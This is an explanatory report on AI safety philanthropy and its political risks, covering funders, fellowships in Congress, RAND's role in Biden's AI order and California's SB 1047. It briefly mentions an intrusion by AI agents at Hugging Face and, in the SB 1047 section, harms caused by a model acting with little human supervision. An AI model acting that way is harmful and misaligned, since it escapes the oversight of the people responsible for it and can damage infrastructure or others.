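# Political backlash and capture accusations as risks of funding AI safety policy

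## What safety funders pay for and how it can provoke opposition

Safety philanthropy means donations that aim to reduce severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI), such as its use in making biological weapons or humans losing control of the systems. Some of the money pays for technical research. The rest goes into policy: think tanks, advisers in government offices, advocacy groups, campaigns for particular laws and, ahead of the 2026 US midterms, election spending.

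Funding for AI safety policy has provoked opposition. Critics call it regulatory capture, meaning control of a regulator or a law by the interests it should govern or by some other narrow group. They disagree about who that group is. Some point to billionaires, some to the effective altruism movement, and others to AI companies that could live with strict rules more easily than their smaller rivals could. The accusation can do damage whether or not it is right in a given case, so a donor who counts only what a campaign might win will misjudge the campaign's value.

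### Who gives

The largest safety funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving began funding AI safety in 2015, seven years before ChatGPT (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In *2025 Letter from the CEO*, Berger (2026) reported growth of over 50% in a year and total giving of over $1 billion in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures. By September 2026 it was on track to give $2 billion that year, according to *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026).

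Those totals also cover vaccines, lead poisoning, farm animals and housing reform, so they are a poor measure of AI funding. A better indication of scale is the $36 million that Coefficient Giving gave in November 2025 to Redwood Research, a safety group that OpenAI later brought in to analyse a break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, has given less but for a long time. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 philanthropy overview* lists $51 million in grants that year. Some of Tallinn's money goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which asks outside evaluators to estimate how much good additional money would do at each applicant. Tallinn then decides how much to defer to each evaluator. The 2025 round had twelve evaluators and came to $34.33 million, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations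 Announcement*. For 2026 the fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million, some of it for climate change and animal welfare.

Donors from the AI companies could soon dwarf both. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, listed its shares in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. Many employees are now rich enough to become large donors too, though most of their shares stay locked up until spring 2027. A month before the listing, *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) predicted that the Anthropic and OpenAI listings would create the world's largest charitable organisations.

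Nobody knows yet how much of this will reach AI safety, let alone AI policy. The new donors are in an unusual position because they hold stock in a company that AI laws would regulate, whereas Moskovitz made his fortune in social media and Tallinn in internet calls. Smith told Berger that some people see Coefficient Giving, a favourite of Anthropic's executives, as the "Anthropic Foundation", and Berger replied that it was "definitely not".

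### What the money buys

Research is the least contentious thing safety funders pay for, followed by think tanks. Tallinn's 2025 round recommended $548,000 for METR, which measures what AI models can do, and $1.6 million for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups in the field. Among think tanks, it recommended about $1 million for a technology and security centre at RAND, $572,000 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and $777,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation, which is on the political right. Coefficient Giving's open *Request for Proposals* on AI governance offered grants that were typically $200,000 to $2 million a year for research, training, policy and legal work.

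Some funders also pay the salaries of policy fellows, who work in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks. Scientific societies have placed fellows in Congress since the 1970s, and the practice drew little notice until Politico reported in 2023 on fellows with safety funding. Berger told Smith that philanthropy should build expertise outside government because it can train people before the state is ready to regulate, and regulators could hire them "down the line". A plan that supporters see as giving government the experts it lacks can look to opponents like donors choosing the regulators.

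Advocacy groups try to change the law directly, by polling voters, briefing legislators and running public campaigns. Four of them, the AI Policy Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and the Secure AI Project, received recommendations totalling $3.3 million in Tallinn's 2025 round, about a tenth of the round's total. In California an outside group can go further by officially sponsoring a bill, which means proposing it to a legislator and organising support for it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Encode both sponsored SB 1047, the AI safety bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024.

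Election spending is the newest thing safety funders pay for. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*, reported a personal gift from Dario Amodei in July 2026. In June, tech workers and unions had launched a $5 million committee to counter more than $100 million of Silicon Valley money behind pro-AI candidates, according to Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*. By October, *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) described safety donors as a force in the midterms.

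Outsiders can find it hard to tell this spending apart from the industry's. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) adds up more than $180 million in political gifts from AI companies and their leaders before the midterms. It lists Anthropic beside OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, although Anthropic wants stricter rules than they do. A campaign-finance watchdog has good reason to group these donors together, since all of them have a stake in the rules, but this means that a safety donor with AI stock starts out under suspicion.

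### Which legal vehicle may do what

US law sorts these activities by the type of organisation that carries them out. Section 501(c)(3) of the tax code covers charities, including private foundations, which usually get their money from one family or company. Section 501(c)(4) covers advocacy groups. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.

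| Vehicle | Lobbying for a law | Elections | Are donors public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation, a kind of 501(c)(3) | Almost none; a tax penalty applies | None for or against a candidate | Yes, and so are its grants |
| Public charity, the ordinary 501(c)(3) | Some, up to a limit | None for or against a candidate | Usually not |
| 501(c)(4) advocacy group | Unlimited | Some, if elections are not its main purpose | Usually not |
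| Super PAC | Not its purpose | Unlimited independent spending | Yes |

The last column has a gap because when an advocacy group gives to a super PAC, the public record shows the group's name but may not show who funded the group. Campaign Legal Center uses the common term "dark money" for election spending by groups that do not disclose their funding sources.

A foundation cannot earmark a grant for lobbying, but it can give general support to a charity that does some lobbying within its own limit. Many organisations therefore pair a charity with a separate advocacy group, as the Center for AI Safety does with its Action Fund. The recommended grants in Tallinn's 2025 round included $289,000 for the charity and $772,000 for the Action Fund, both as general support.

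Tax law also defines lobbying narrowly, as an attempt to influence specific legislation. A study that sets out the evidence fully and then supports or opposes a bill generally falls outside the definition, as does training a future congressional adviser. Staying well within the law protects a funder in an audit, but it does much less to prevent bad press, because the funder can still look to an opponent like someone buying policy.

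### Effective altruism and hits-based giving

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good using evidence and calculation. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026), a hostile account, accurately quotes the Centre for Effective Altruism's definition, which includes combining "compassion and care with evidence and reason". The movement's causes range from malaria nets to AI safety and shrimp welfare. Many safety funders and their staff came out of the movement, which suffered badly when its most famous donor, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, fell in a fraud scandal. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) describes the movement as having been nearly discredited. Berger told Smith that the label "has a lot of baggage" and that many Coefficient Giving staff have no tie to it,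 but acknowledged that the organisation still funds much of the movement's infrastructure. The label is useful to opponents because it links funders, grantees and officials who may never have met, so damage to one can spread to the others.

*Hits-based giving* (Karnofsky, 2016), written for Open Philanthropy, argues that a funder should back many projects that will probably fail, even projects with a 90% chance of failure, because a few enormous successes can make up for the rest. It compares two $1 million grants, one that will certainly prevent 500 premature deaths and another with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Their expected value is the same, so a hits-based funder should have no preference between them. Karnofsky's historical examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research, which led to the Green Revolution, and the private funding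 behind the contraceptive pill. Several of the hits were fiercely controversial at the time, and the essay concludes that a funder seeking hits should not make great efforts to avoid adversarial situations.

A failed research grant usually wastes only the money spent, but a failed policy grant can also set its cause back. Suppose a campaign has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 deaths, a 60% chance of achieving nothing, and a 30% chance of provoking opponents who set the cause back by the equivalent of 1,000 deaths. The risk of backlash reduces the campaign's expected benefit from 500 deaths prevented to 200. If the setback were equivalent to 2,000 deaths, the expected value would be minus 100, so the grant would do harm on average. These numbers are invented, and a serious estimate would need more terms, but they show that a modest risk of backlash can cancel a grant's expected benefit.

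Karnofsky's essay addresses part of the problem by advising funders to ask how much damage a project could do if it turned out to be misguided. It has less advice on how one political failure can hurt other projects. A failed crop experiment doesn't affect the next experiment's chances, but a campaign that unites an industry against it lowers the odds for every other safety group in the same capital, including those that advised against the campaign.

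There is also a fair objection to using this style of giving in politics at all. Berger told Smith that philanthropy is well placed to support causes that are "sort of non-majoritarian", where the ethical argument is strong but most voters might not back it. That seems right for a malaria vaccine, since nobody has to take part. But a law binds people who never agreed to the donor's argument, and they are entitled to ask who paid for it. Donors can answer that majorities may still reject the law and that the companies on the other side are spending too, but the question is still legitimate.

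### How a grant turns into backlash

Backlash is organised opposition, provoked by a policy effort, that leaves the effort's aims or backers worse off than before. Ordinary defeat does not count as backlash, because a bill can fail for lack of votes and leave its supporters about where they started.

Backlash to a campaign may kill a bill that would otherwise have passed, or opponents may stay organised and block the next one. The most sweeping form is preemption, in which a higher level of government bars a lower one from making its own rules. A fight over one state's bill could then leave all fifty states unable to act.

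The cause can also lose credibility if officials assume that somebody paid for the warnings about AI, or become partisan if one party adopts it and the other opposes it by reflex. Either outcome harms researchers who never took a grant and is difficult to reverse.

Opponents may also punish the funder and its grantees through subpoenas, lawsuits, tax inquiries or new limits on what foundations may do. This can harm work unrelated to AI. A foundation that funds both AI policy and malaria vaccines puts the vaccines at some risk when it enters a political fight. The three kinds of damage can occur separately. For example, a campaign can get its law passed and opponents can still punish its backers.

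A grant leads to these results by steps:

1. A funder makes a grant for policy work.
2. The link becomes visible. Somebody traces the money to an adviser, a report or a bill. Open funders make this easy, since the Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its grants by name and amount.
3. An accusation follows. In September 2026 the Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, ran Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. The funding link is the whole of that headline, and the quotation marks around "independent" supply the charge.
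4. Opponents countermobilise: they raise money, form groups or recruit politicians in response.
5. Policy changes, through a veto, a weaker text, a preemption clause or a rule aimed at foundations.
6. The funder, its grantees and the cause pay a price.

Most grants never get past the first step, and many accusations go no further than news stories because nobody with money takes them up. The step from accusation to countermobilisation is the most important to watch, and it is also where cause and effect are hardest to separate. A company that expects a law to cost it billions will fight the law whoever pays for the campaign, and it will use any accusation available. In that case the funding link gave the opposition a slogan but did not create the opposition. Only the attributable share of a loss, meaning the part that would not have occurred without the funder's involvement, should be counted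 against the grant.

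## Funded fellows in Congress and federal agencies

AI safety funders first drew sustained criticism in the national press over policy fellowships. In October 2023 Politico reported that a charity that received money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was paying the salaries of AI advisers across Washington. Within nine months a senator had opened an inquiry that cited the article. Enough time has passed to assess how the criticism affected the fellowship and its funders.

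### How a fellowship works

The charity was the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began as a project of Open Philanthropy in 2022. Its co-founder Remco Zwetsloot explained the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023):

1. Horizon selects people with technical knowledge, mostly of AI or biotechnology. It trains them part-time for about ten weeks in how Washington works and how to write for officials.
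2. The fellows talk to possible hosts, which include Senate offices, congressional committees, federal departments and think tanks. A placement goes ahead only if both sides want it.
3. Horizon pays the fellow to work full-time for the host for a year or two. The fellow and the host decide what the fellow works on.

In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and junior fellows, mainly recent graduates, earned $70,000. Zwetsloot wanted salaries high enough not to put people off but low enough not to attract anyone who would later refuse a government wage. For the 2026 group, salaries rose to $113,000 and $75,000, plus $15,000 towards health care, according to Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*, a listing in a grants database.

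The host gets a full-time specialist for free. The donor pays Horizon, which pays the fellow. Zwetsloot regards this separation as a safeguard and said that Horizon turns down donors who want the fellowship to bring about particular policy outcomes. Critics see the separation as a way to hide the donor.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits and universities lend employees to federal agencies and keep paying their salaries. Each loan needs a written agreement, but agencies don't have to report the loans to the government's central personnel office. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, complained about this gap in a July 2024 letter to the National Science Foundation (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Such loans are common. The foundation alone had just asked for money to help support 1,630 of these positions.

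The House and Senate have their own rules, although press accounts often apply the Act to Congress as well. The Senate requires outsiders who work full-time in an office for more than ninety days to accept its code of conduct in writing. Under House ethics guidance, a fellow's duties should not benefit the sponsoring organisation, except by broadening the fellow's knowledge. That standard clearly poses a problem for a donor who would profit from a bill. It is much less clear whether a donor "benefits" when a bill merely moves closer to the donor's views, and much of the argument about Horizon is about that question.

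Congressional offices badly lack expertise, which is why they accept fellows. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment produced some 750 reports in 23 years, but a Republican majority that wanted smaller government closed it in 1995. It cost $22 million a year at the time, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation told Transformer that staff now come to him because their boss "wants to do something on AI", with no further direction. As late as October 2026, apparently no member of the House employed anyone to work only on AI. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reported that Moran, a Texas Republican, was about to hire the first.

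Without fellows, congressional staff tend to ask tech companies for technical advice. *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* (Bordelon, 2023) describes how Travis Moore, then a congressman's legislative director, had to work out a position on a cybersecurity bill. Nobody in Congress could answer his questions, so he went to a big tech company, which made him "deeply uncomfortable". He later founded TechCongress, a fellowship that has placed technologists on Capitol Hill since 2016. The best argument for fellows on outside salaries is that an office that turns one away doesn't get a neutral civil servant instead and may well end up relying on a lobbyist.

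### What Politico reported about Horizon

Brendan Bordelon's first Politico article on the subject, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (13 October 2023), described more than a dozen AI fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded through Horizon. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the majority leader's three chief lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had just proposed requiring companies to get a licence to work on advanced AI, also had one, who had come directly from OpenAI.

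Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, on the House Science and Senate Commerce committees, and at think tanks. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. Horizon was not yet a legal entity, so its founders started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy.

Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the funding itself. He argued that congressional fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws or brief members on subjects where their backers could gain. Because Open Philanthropy had ties to OpenAI and Anthropic, he described the fellowship as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called it a conflict of interest. Critics have raised a similar objection to donor-funded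 lawyers in the offices of state attorneys general.

Two academics worried more that the fellows' concerns would crowd out other issues. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, expected a focus on human extinction to steer Congress away from bias, misinformation and privacy. She also thought licences would entrench the few companies able to get them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said Congress might give technology "one shot" before losing interest.

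David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, made a narrower complaint. He thought Horizon's role as intermediary looked like an attempt to hide where the money came from, and he wanted full disclosure. He asked readers to imagine a pro-Israel lobby group paying foreign policy advisers in Congress through a foundation that seemed independent.

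Zwetsloot replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and did not direct fellows to particular offices. He did not answer when asked how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows and was not seeking financial gain. He also argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and so help their smaller rivals.

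Stretton's ban on fellows working in their funder's area of interest would rule out most specialised fellowships, including ones on health or climate, because foundations usually fund work on subjects they care about. Skaggs's demand for disclosure would let those programmes continue, and senators could still consider the donor when judging a fellow's advice.

The article established where fellows sat and who had paid for them. It also uncovered an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy wrote that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its "interests in global catastrophic risks". In the same document, Open Philanthropy said it valued ideological diversity and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. Horizon's later web page no longer included the wording about shared interests. Zwetsloot's denial may therefore have been accurate for Horizon in 2023,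 but Open Philanthropy had at least advertised for people who shared its concerns.

Bordelon did not show that any fellow had changed a bill. Open Philanthropy's website listed drafting legislation among the fellows' tasks, and photographs showed at least two of them at a closed Senate forum on AI. But Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow worked on licensing, Young's office said its biosecurity fellow had little to do with AI policy, and the Senate Commerce Committee's fellow had worked mostly on a semiconductor and research law. The fellows may still have had influence, since outsiders can rarely see what a junior adviser contributes, but a headline about a network that "took over Washington" went well beyond the evidence.

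Later accounts made stronger accusations. Four days after the Politico article, Lazzaro (2023) wrote in Fortune's *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although Politico had found much of its information on Horizon's own website. A New York Post headline in March 2024 described effective altruists as "secretly placing followers" in the White House. Cruz's letter to the National Science Foundation cited both Politico and the Post. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* announced letters to four agencies. In it, Cruz concluded that "large AI technology companies" were influencing policy from the inside, although the funding had come from Moskovitz's foundation.

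### RAND and President Biden's AI order

The evidence of influence is stronger for RAND, a US think tank. In April and May 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it $5.5 million for work on AI and $10 million for work on biosecurity, which its chief executive, Jason Matheny, could spend at his discretion. Matheny had served in the Biden White House. According to Open Philanthropy's website, he put the April money into a research fund and a technology policy training programme.

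That same April, Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, emailed a plan for licensing advanced AI to members of another donor's policy network. He told them that about 40 congressional staff had received the plan and asked them to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email to Bordelon and said Alstott wanted discretion because the plan was not final.

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required developers of the most powerful models to report on their training and safety tests, and owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters. In December Bordelon published another article, on RAND's part in the order. He had obtained a recording of an internal RAND meeting at which some employees objected to the think tank's AI work. Schreckinger's (2023) *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* described their fear that RAND had become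 a vehicle for inserting effective altruism into policy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Matheny had told an internal meeting in October that RAND's analyses "informed" new export controls and an executive action due the following week.

How much of the order RAND wrote is disputed. In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz wrote that Politico had reported "substantial" written drafts from RAND staff, especially for section 4, whereas RAND's spokesperson spoke only of initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order contained all six recommendations that a senior RAND official had made to Congress the month before. An unnamed AI researcher told Politico that RAND was an "influence operation" rather than a source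 of technical help because it was the first to propose key provisions. The partisan site Liberty Nation repeated the passage.

The order clearly included RAND's ideas, but it is harder to show that Open Philanthropy's money put them there. Matheny and Alstott had both worked on technology policy in the same White House before they joined RAND, and it would probably have listened to them without a grant. The order also required only reporting, not the licences that Alstott had proposed in April. The grants plausibly paid for staff time, so that RAND had drafts ready when the White House wanted them.

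Bordelon did not allege that Open Philanthropy dictated conclusions. He told Schreckinger that it often attached few conditions beyond a subject area. But he thought that so much money for one subject made sceptics reluctant to criticise it on the record, until think tanks began to say the same thing. His evidence, which was what policy people had told him privately, is thin. Still, this is a more believable account of how a donor shapes a debate than dictation is, because a funder that chooses the subject has less need to dictate the conclusions.

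RAND also came up in a dispute between Congress and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Biden's order had assigned NIST to set up an AI Safety Institute, and in November 2023 NIST told House Science Committee staff that it meant to fund two outside groups, with no sign of an open competition. On 14 December six members of the committee wrote to NIST to object, and warned that AI safety research often failed to provide evidence for its claims. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023) lists three Democrats and three Republicans as signatories.

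Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* named RAND as a recipient, citing two anonymous people who said they knew of the plan. The letter did not name RAND as a recipient, but its footnotes listed a RAND study of AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had made no decisions.

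The complaints concerned procedure and scientific quality, and an open competition would have addressed many of them. At least one signatory later backed AI rules. Jay Obernolte, one of the three Republicans, joined a Democrat in June 2026 to release a draft law for governing the most advanced models.

### Fellows whom AI companies paid for

Like some other scientific societies, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has long placed fellows in Congress and federal agencies. At a dinner in July 2023, Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who advised both Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI, urged the society's head to add a group of AI specialists quickly. By October, six were working in Congress. Two were in the offices of Heinrich and Rounds, who already had Horizon fellows. The others went to the Senate Banking Committee and to Senators Ron Wyden, Bill Cassidy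 and Mark Kelly.

Bordelon reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35% of the money, which Mundie had raised by approaching friends at the companies. Horizon contributed $150,000 from its general funds. AAAS said that the companies had no say in who became a fellow or where the fellows went, and Open Philanthropy had said much the same about Horizon. Mundie defended the companies' involvement, arguing that good policy needs advice from people who build the technology.

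Company money at first drew the same charge from Stretton, who called it a conflict of interest and compared it to big banks paying for staff on the Banking Committee. If anything, the charge fits the companies better, since they sell the products that Congress was thinking of regulating. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation was harsher about two fellows at the Congressional Black Caucus Foundation whose positions were named after Google and Facebook. He thought the arrangement was probably legal but "almost certainly" unethical.

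But the charge against the companies did not last as long. Cruz's July 2024 letter to the National Science Foundation left out the AAAS group and named Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive whose philanthropy had indirectly paid White House science staff. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) had already criticised Schmidt's arrangement from within the privacy movement, so safety donors were not the first to use the practice or to be criticised for it. Six fellows at a long-established society were a smaller target than a growing institute, and the companies' motive was too ordinary to need explaining, whereas effective altruism was an unfamiliar movement that reporters could trace. Judging from these two programmes, a donor promoting a cause may attract more lasting suspicion than a company, even when the company has more to gain.

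TechCongress drew less criticism than either. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman provided its first funding, but by 2023 it had stopped taking corporate gifts and relied on foundations such as Knight and Ford. It also recruits generalists, and Moore told Bordelon that an applicant who only wants to work on AI is a "red flag". According to the donor directory fundsforNGOs, Horizon says it also refuses corporate and government money, but it specialises in AI and biotechnology, the two fields its first funder worries about most.

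### What the criticism cost

Horizon kept growing. By early 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's job advertisement *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)*. That figure isn't directly comparable with the "more than a dozen" of October 2023, which counted AI fellows on its payroll at one time, but hosts clearly kept accepting fellows. Over roughly the same two years, TechCongress went from nearly 100 fellows to 130, of whom 30 became full-time congressional staff, according to its *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025).

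Republican offices also took Horizon fellows. In late 2025 the Washington Examiner, in an unfriendly article, counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. The Heritage Foundation, a leading conservative think tank, had taken Horizon fellows too. One Republican host was Senator Jim Banks of Indiana, who introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American buyers of advanced chips priority over foreign ones.

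The Examiner found stronger evidence than Politico had in 2023 that fellows were working on a policy safety donors like. Horizon's profile of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee credited her with "supporting export controls" on chips, and a fellow at the agency that runs those controls had researched what they could do about AI and biological risks. Both then received offers to stay in government. But security hawks in both parties wanted the controls for their own reasons. Banks's office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether its fellow had helped with the bill. A person close to Horizon said that fellows disagreed about export controls, and some had published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

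Funding for Horizon and RAND also continued. Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, the year of the first article. RAND continued to receive support, though in smaller gifts. Open Philanthropy (2024) recorded another $2.5 million for Matheny to spend, part of it again for policy training, and Open Philanthropy later added $6 million for RAND's technology and security centre. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* (2025) lists a further $2.5 million in May 2025.

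Founders Pledge, which advises donors, found in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that every fellow had secured a placement and that everyone who had finished had stayed in policy or public service. The assessment covers only the early groups of fellows, and Founders Pledge was making a case for giving Horizon more money, but nothing in it suggests that the bad press had discouraged hosts.

Cruz could ask for documents but not compel them, because he was then the senior member of the minority party on his committee. His letter to RAND demanded the names of everyone who had worked on Biden's order and of anyone at RAND paid by another organisation. Producing such lists takes time and frightens staff. The link to Open Philanthropy helped Cruz justify the request.

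A larger loss came in January 2025, when President Trump revoked Biden's order. The funders seem to have had little to do with it. In his letter to RAND, Cruz wrote far more about social media censorship than about Open Philanthropy, and treated the order as a new opportunity to "spy on Americans and restrict speech". Conservatives who saw the order that way already had enough reason to want it revoked. The donors gave them another argument, but the order would very likely have been revoked anyway.

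The reputational damage has outlasted the inquiry. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* used public records to revisit the case of Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University scholar who had been on loan to the Biden White House. Open Philanthropy had provided almost all the funding for his research centre at Georgetown. The records weaken the suspicion in one respect, since they show that the federal government reimbursed Georgetown for his salary every month. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

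By September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism by name for spreading AI "doom" (Forlini, 2026, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). A past link to Open Philanthropy could now hurt a former fellow's chances of getting a government job. Horizon's figures omit offices that quietly decline a fellow and candidates who never apply, so the growth in placements doesn't rule out serious harm. Horizon might have grown faster without the criticism, or might now find it easier to place people with the administration's allies.

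Skaggs's complaint about disclosure has become harder to answer since 2023. The two largest 2024 gifts to Horizon listed in Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, were $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both organisations manage donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend gifts without their names appearing in the public filing. Donors have many innocent reasons to use these funds, such as simpler paperwork, but a senator who looked up those gifts to see who was paying for an adviser would find only the fund manager's name.

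## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

In California, groups with ties to AI safety donors went beyond advising officials and sponsored a bill. SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, would have made the companies that train the most powerful AI models responsible for preventing catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Enough has happened since to assess whether the fight over the bill set back AI safety policy.

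### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to any AI model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million of computing power. A company that trained such a model further (fine-tuning) took on the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent over $10 million. These thresholds left out university labs and all but the richest start-ups.

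The bill was about "critical harms". These included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or cost at least $500 million. They also included damage on that scale by a model acting with little human supervision. A developer had duties at each stage:

1. Before training a model, it had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety protocol. It had to publish the protocol but could black out trade secrets.
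2. Before releasing the model, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of one.
3. Every year, a senior executive had to sign a statement of compliance. From 2026 the developer also had to hire an outside auditor.
4. If a safety incident occurred, it had to tell the state attorney general within 72 hours of learning about it.

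The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. If the violation caused death, injury or damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or 30% for later violations. A company that had spent $100 million on that computing power risked a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation, plus damages.

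The bill also protected whistleblowers and made operators of large computing clusters identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve changes to the 10^26 figure. The bill also started the planning of CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

An earlier version, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analysed for a hearing on 2 April, was stricter. It had no $100 million minimum, and it covered any model likely to perform as well as one above the computing limit. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities and certify the answer under penalty of perjury to a new Frontier Model Division. Courts could order a company to delete a model.

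LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists at least six amended versions between May and 22 August. By the end, legislators had replaced the perjury certificate with the executive's signed statement and the new division with the board, and had added the $100 million floor. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic hesitated over an earlier version but supported the bill after legislators adopted some of its suggestions.

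### The sponsors and the votes

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco known for his housing laws, wrote the bill. Astral Codex Ten, which supported the bill and relied partly on anonymous campaigners, cites a New York Times report that Wiener got the idea at "A.I. salons" in the city, where researchers and entrepreneurs discussed AI's future. In 2023 he introduced an intent bill, which states what legislators plan to do but imposes no duties. He introduced SB 1047 in February 2024.

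It had three co-sponsors:

- The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a research group led by Dan Hendrycks, who also advised Elon Musk's company xAI on safety. Astral Codex Ten assumes that it supplied the technical expertise.
- Encode Justice, now called Encode, is a youth group that teenagers founded. It recruited more than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA to support the bill.
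- Economic Security California Action is a progressive group that wants the benefits of AI spread widely. It came up with CalCompute, and someone then combined its wish list with the safety groups' into one bill.

The link to safety donors is clearest for the Center for AI Safety, which had received grants from Open Philanthropy. The Action Fund usually does not have to name its donors, and Tallinn's 2025 recommendations for it and for Encode came too late to show who funded the 2024 campaign. Economic Security California Action did not come out of the safety movement. An opponent who called SB 1047 an effective altruism project was therefore describing only part of the coalition behind it.

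The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate followed by 30 to 9 the next day, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Astral Codex Ten gives the counts as 49 to 15 and 29 to 9. Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll for which supporters and opponents had worked out a fair wording together.

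### How the opposition formed

By the bill's April hearing, the technology lobby group Chamber of Progress and a coalition of industry associations had come out against it. OpenAI, Meta and Google later opposed it too, but xAI supported it.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz ran the loudest campaign against SB 1047. Astral Codex Ten calls the campaign dishonest but suggests that investors with personal ties to Newsom had more political influence. Ron Conway, a start-up investor, gave $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021 and apparently lobbied against the bill. Reid Hoffman, TechCongress's first funder, and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up programme Y Combinator, also opposed it.

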